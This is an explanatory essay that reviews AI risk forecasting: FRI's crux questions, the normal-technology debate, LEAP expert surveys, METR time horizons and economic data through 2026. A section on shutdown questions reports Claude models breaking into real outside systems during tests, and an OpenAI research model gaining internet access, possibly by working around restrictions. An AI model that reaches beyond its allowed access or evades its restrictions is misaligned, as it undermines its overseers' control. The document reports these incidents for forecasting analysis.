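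The skeptics gave this event twice the probability that the concerned group did, so they made the better forecast. But the question was unlikely to change minds, because neither group thought AI's mathematical ability indicated much about the risk of catastrophe. The question had no value for the median skeptic and 0.29% of the maximum value for the median concerned participant. The concerned group put the probability of catastrophe at 20% with such a solution and 23.75% without one.

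The same proof is also relevant to the coding question. Williams thinks it probably contains more Lean than humans have ever written, so AI presumably wrote most of it. A proof that passes the checkers is about as close to bug-free as code gets. But a proof library has a built-in test of correctness that ordinary software lacks, and one success doesn't show that AI can do this reliably.

### Did any developer shut down a power-seeking AI?

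The shutdown question is the hardest to judge. It requires an AI system to first show one of seven listed behaviors, including hacking, taking control of a bank account and getting around its developers' restrictions. The developers must then try to disable or destroy it, by choice or because a regulator compels them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Hacking is on FRI's list, though a judge might ask how "autonomous" it was when the test called for hacking. The second condition is a bigger obstacle, because stopping a test falls well short of disabling or destroying a model.

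A pause at OpenAI comes closer. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. If the model got that access by working around its restrictions, its behavior is on the list, and a pause does disable a system for a while. On a stricter reading, a model that can return to training eleven days later was not disabled in the intended sense. An earlier two-week pause, which Axios reported in August, covered only some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Neither pause comes close to satisfying another FRI question, which requires an enforced international halt of at least six months.

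The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 30% given a "yes" to the shutdown question and 17.8% given a "no", while the skeptics' medians were 0.20% and 0.12%. But participants probably had different events in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who expects dangerous AI will imagine a "yes" as something alarming, while a skeptic will imagine a case that barely meets the criteria. The events of 2026 look more like the skeptic's version, so they may raise the concerned group's estimate less than its forecasts imply.

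### The open questions

The 2026 break-ins show that models can get into systems they shouldn't, which may help with acquiring resources. They don't show that a model can keep copies of itself running while people try to switch it off, so they don't settle the replication question. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found fast progress, largely on software tasks. That makes the concerned group's 25% look more reasonable than the skeptics' 1%, but it isn't a finding about replication.

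The question on mandatory testing also remains open, though the US has moved toward it. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes a June executive order under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The framework is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, though the analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. FRI's question, however, is about a regulation that requires tests.

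The forecasting question specifies a contest in 2030, half of it on subjects with long statistical records and half on subjects without them. ForecastBench, a continually updated test that Karger and colleagues presented in 2025, can track progress on the question until then but can't settle it. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The best model's Brier score, a measure of squared error, was 0.195, and the market's was 0.116. The comparison may overstate the market's advantage, because the models had no web search and saw at most ten news articles per question. Developers have since released stronger models.

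The outcome of the questions about changes of mind depends on what people say by 2030. The question about alignment researchers names five people but doesn't give their starting estimates, so a judge would first have to establish what each of them believed in 2023.

It is too early to say which group forecast better. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be settled early only if the answer is "yes", so a tally taken now favors the group that gave higher probabilities. That was usually the concerned group, though not on mathematics.

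### The search for better questions

FRI hoped for stronger cruxes than these and invited readers to suggest some. The group rankings understate how useful the questions were to individuals, because a participant's best question often had little value for others in the group. The best question for the median concerned participant had 5.29% of the maximum value, and the best for the median skeptic had 9.53%.

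For *Conditional Trees* (2024), a separate project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would shift their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 questions and had eight superforecasters rate them. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

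The highest-scoring 2030 question in that comparison had 3.55% of the maximum value. It asks whether AI systems will take away important freedoms on a large scale, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Its score isn't directly comparable to the 1.15% for the skeptics' leading question in the 2023 study, because the 3.55% is a mean, which a few high ratings can raise, and the 1.15% is a median. The raters were also relatively skeptical superforecasters, so their scores can't show whether a question would bring the two sides together. The old division reappeared, with superforecasters preferring questions about concrete harm and experts more interested in advanced abilities and alignment.

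The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if an early disaster occurred than if it didn't. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project raised a further problem, which is that such a disaster might lower the risk by frightening governments and companies into acting. Like a new regulation, a disaster is a sign of danger but may also make people safer, and forecasters can reasonably disagree about which matters more.

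Two papers from 2026 test whether language models can find cruxes. In one, Dai and colleagues measured real changes in belief, whereas FRI had to rely on people's guesses about how they would react to an event. They gave eight models 293 questions from Polymarket and asked each model to propose, for each question, an event that would resolve within a 30-day window and shift the odds. They compared the market price in the 24 hours before and after that event. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random and 0.129 for the best moment picked in hindsight. More capable models scored higher, so newer models may do better.

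One of their examples shows how much wording matters. After a theft of jewels from the Louvre, two models proposed nearly identical cruxes for whether any would be returned. One was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it scored 0.135 bits. The other also required that the suspect be charged, which happened four days later, after the market had reacted. It scored 0.002 bits. So the two readings of "avoiding being deactivated" could easily differ widely in value too. The method doesn't transfer directly to extinction by 2100, however, because it needs an active market whose price reacts to news.

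In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the same events many times and picked out the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. They also asked models to name those questions in advance. The advance lists matched the real disagreements worse than a random shuffle would have. FRI's method relies on people being able to name such questions in advance. People may be better at this than language models, but the concerned group's reaction to the politics of 2023 is a reason to doubt that they can do it.

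## Is AI behaving like a normal technology so far?

Two of FRI's skeptics had argued that people would take a long time to put AI to use. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general account of AI around that delay in *AI as Normal Technology*. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, and separates three processes that run at different speeds: researchers invent methods, companies build applications with them, and the applications spread through the economy, a stage called diffusion. "Normal" means that the change is gradual and that AI remains a tool. A normal technology can still have large effects, as electricity did in almost every industry.

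In slides with the same title, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Large language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is an application. Early adopters use it to make simple apps. The last stage is adaptation, which Narayanan illustrates with "extreme personalization", presumably software made to order for each user.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to lag decades behind AI's abilities in fields where mistakes are dangerous or expensive, because organizations and regulators have to adjust first. They also think exam and benchmark scores are poor guides to economic impact. Passing a professional exam shows that the methods have improved, but a company still has to turn the model into a product that can do a professional's work.

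On the normal technology view, AI could improve very quickly for years while most of the economy changed slowly, so a jump in benchmark scores can't refute the view. Rapid adoption in hospitals, courts or power grids would count against it, as would AI that had enormous effects without first spreading through the economy.

### What if AI does the research?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its scenario *AI 2027* in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The group expects AI to transform the world within a decade, possibly with superintelligence and swarms of solar collectors around the sun. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, it says it expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year economic improvement.

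Automated AI research is the best reply to the normal-technology view because it needs little diffusion. Most obstacles to adoption lie with customers and regulators, but an AI company can use a model to write its research code without approval from a customer such as a hospital. If the model speeds up the research, a better model arrives sooner and speeds it up again. A few companies could then produce extremely capable AI while everyone else was still learning to use an earlier generation. The feedback may be weak, however, because research also needs computing power and experiments, and faster coding might just leave researchers waiting for those.

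The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Two are about speed: that society will be slow to adopt advanced AI, and that there are strict limits on how fast AI can progress. Others are about danger, including the claim that people can control AI without solving alignment. Someone could accept the group's arguments about speed and still reject those about danger.

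The two sides make similar predictions for the next few years. According to the Asterisk statement, AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, even as its economic impact becomes comparable to the internet's. Both sides also regard alignment as unsolved and want to prevent AI from improving itself without oversight. Both expected economic data from 2026 to look ordinary, so such data does little to show which side is right.

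Neither side has moved much since. Two months before the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the *AI 2027* team, moves its forecast of advanced AI slightly earlier. One milestone it forecasts is an "automated coder", an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI.

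### How far forecasters underestimated AI

The 2022 tournament provides the longest record of how forecasters on both sides of the risk debate performed. By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
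|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI improves. Nine of them were among the eleven skeptics in FRI's later study, but the result is only a weak reason to distrust those nine in particular, because the averages cover all the superforecasters who answered.

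The domain experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts just tended to expect fast progress in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology.

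Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI found almost no correlation between how accurately people predicted 2024 and how much risk they forecast by 2100. But that accuracy was measured across every subject in the tournament, including bioweapons and nuclear arms, so the finding doesn't show whether the people who were right about AI benchmarks were also more worried about AI.

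Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a benchmark on which forecasters guessed slightly too high, though Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, thinks chance might explain the miss. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but Epoch points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far off.

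### What experts expect by 2040

In June 2025 FRI began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-authored, describes the panel's 339 experts. *Introducing LEAP* lists them as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

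One question comes close to asking whether AI is a normal technology. It asks how likely AI is, by the end of 2040, to reach each of several levels of "net impact on human society", judged against earlier technologies. The levels come from the forecaster Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale":

- Level 5 is a technology of the month, such as a leading brand of windshield wipers.
- Level 6 is a technology of the year, such as the VCR.
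- Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards or social media.
- Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity or the automobile.
- Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution.
- Level 10 is an event that defines an epoch, such as the rise of humans.

In summer 2025 the experts gave an average probability of 63% to Level 8 or above and 32% to Level 9 or above. The public's figures were 43% and 22%. FRI repeated the question in April and May 2026, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

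| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts halved in nine months, mostly because the superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact. In 2025, superforecasters most often named "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level (38% of them), and in 2026 they most often named "technology of the century" (43%). FRI's eight weeks of debate in 2023 produced no comparable narrowing, although that debate was about catastrophe and this question is about impact of any kind.

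The 2026 answers don't clearly favor either side. Experts gave 35% to Level 8, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity, and another 35% to the two levels above it. Level 8 could still mean fast change, because electricity took several decades to transform factories, and an impact of that size by 2040 would be quick by historical standards. FRI will never score this question, because the answer is a matter of judgment.

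The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that can outperform a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen around 2050 if it does. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a date of 2047.

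### The disputed scenario question

Another LEAP question drew criticism that affects how its answers can be used. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would, in that year, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can outdo the best human workers. The question covers what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

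Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that a share of panelists is not a probability. Consider someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, expects the panel to recognize it 90% of the time, and expects the panel to announce it wrongly 20% of the time. For that person, the chance of the panel choosing "rapid" is

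0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%.

Even this differs from FRI's question, which was how many panelists would choose each scenario. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably misread it too. FRI corrected the wording of its report. Karger defended the design, saying that FRI can score a forecast of the panel's vote, whereas nobody can objectively score an opinion about whether progress was rapid. He also said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. That seems fair, but the 23% still isn't an estimate of how likely experts think rapid progress is.

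Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, which forecasters on the site Metaculus did not expect until 2032. The slow scenario also has AI rarely finding new solutions to difficult problems, and the Riemann proof has since made that description wrong for mathematics. A panelist in 2030 may have to choose between descriptions that are each right about some abilities and wrong about others.

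The proof also shows that the experts' expectations in 2025 were too low. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The proof came little more than a year later, although LEAP's rules still require a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, before it counts.

### Fast models, slower economy

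METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The longest time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

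According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, time horizons grew only about threefold a year before 2024. The article predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. The November figures show no slowdown yet. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR also had to find longer tasks to keep up, because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less.

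LEAP's forecasters have also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In the spring 2026 survey, they predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

These are mostly software tasks, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who take the results as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* confirms a speed-up on several measures, starting with the reasoning models of 2024, but warns that it may not extend to work that is hard to check. METR's November report finds improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which partly eases that worry.

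AI's effect on software gets smaller at each step from writing code to reaching users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts this sort of pattern, since writing code is only one step between an idea and a product people use.

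It is also a reason for caution about automated research. METR finds that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimization, so AI can do parts of an AI researcher's job. How much the research speeds up overall also depends on the other steps. AI companies may have fewer of these than a software business because they don't have to wait for customers, but they still need computing power and time for experiments.

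Adoption by ordinary businesses looks fairly normal. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares firms' predictions of their own AI use with their later use, based on a US Census Bureau survey from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms had expected, then briefly faster, and lately about as fast. The number of firms that use AI is a poor measure of how much of their work it does. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI assisted with 4.1% of US work hours in November 2024, and their median expert expects 18% by 2030.

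The job market has not changed dramatically either. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. The layoff count could overstate AI's effect, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or understate it, because they may also quietly stop hiring.

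GDP is harder to interpret, because spending on AI raises it before anyone benefits from using AI. The economist Jason Furman, whom Murphy and colleagues cite, attributed roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025 to the AI boom. Much of that growth came from investment in equipment and software. A country can build data centers quickly even if its hospitals take decades to reorganize around AI.

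*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper by FRI and several universities, treats the pace of AI progress and its effect on growth as separate questions. The same distinction is useful in assessing the views of FRI's two groups. Rapid gains in ability count against any skeptic who expected slow technical progress, but not against Ash and Blake, who expected people to be slow to use what AI made possible. The adoption figures so far are consistent with their view.

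Nor does ordinary growth in 2026 count for much against the concerned group. The world economy usually grows by about 3% a year, far below the 15% in the growth question. Suppose the concerned group had divided its 43% evenly among the 47 years from 2024 to 2070. Three years without a boom would then reduce the forecast to

(0.43 − 0.027) / (1 − 0.027) ≈ 41%.

The real change should be even smaller, because anyone who expects such a boom probably expects it later than 2026.

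### Does faster progress mean more danger?

LEAP's panelists think it does. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for the slow and rapid scenarios described above.

| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
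|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel argued that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and frighten governments into acting.

The fivefold increase by 2100 suggests that the pace of progress matters more to these experts than the growth question did to FRI's concerned group. But even assuming rapid progress, the median expert sees only a 10% chance of such a catastrophe this century. FRI's concerned group put the chance of a much worse one, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity, at 32%.
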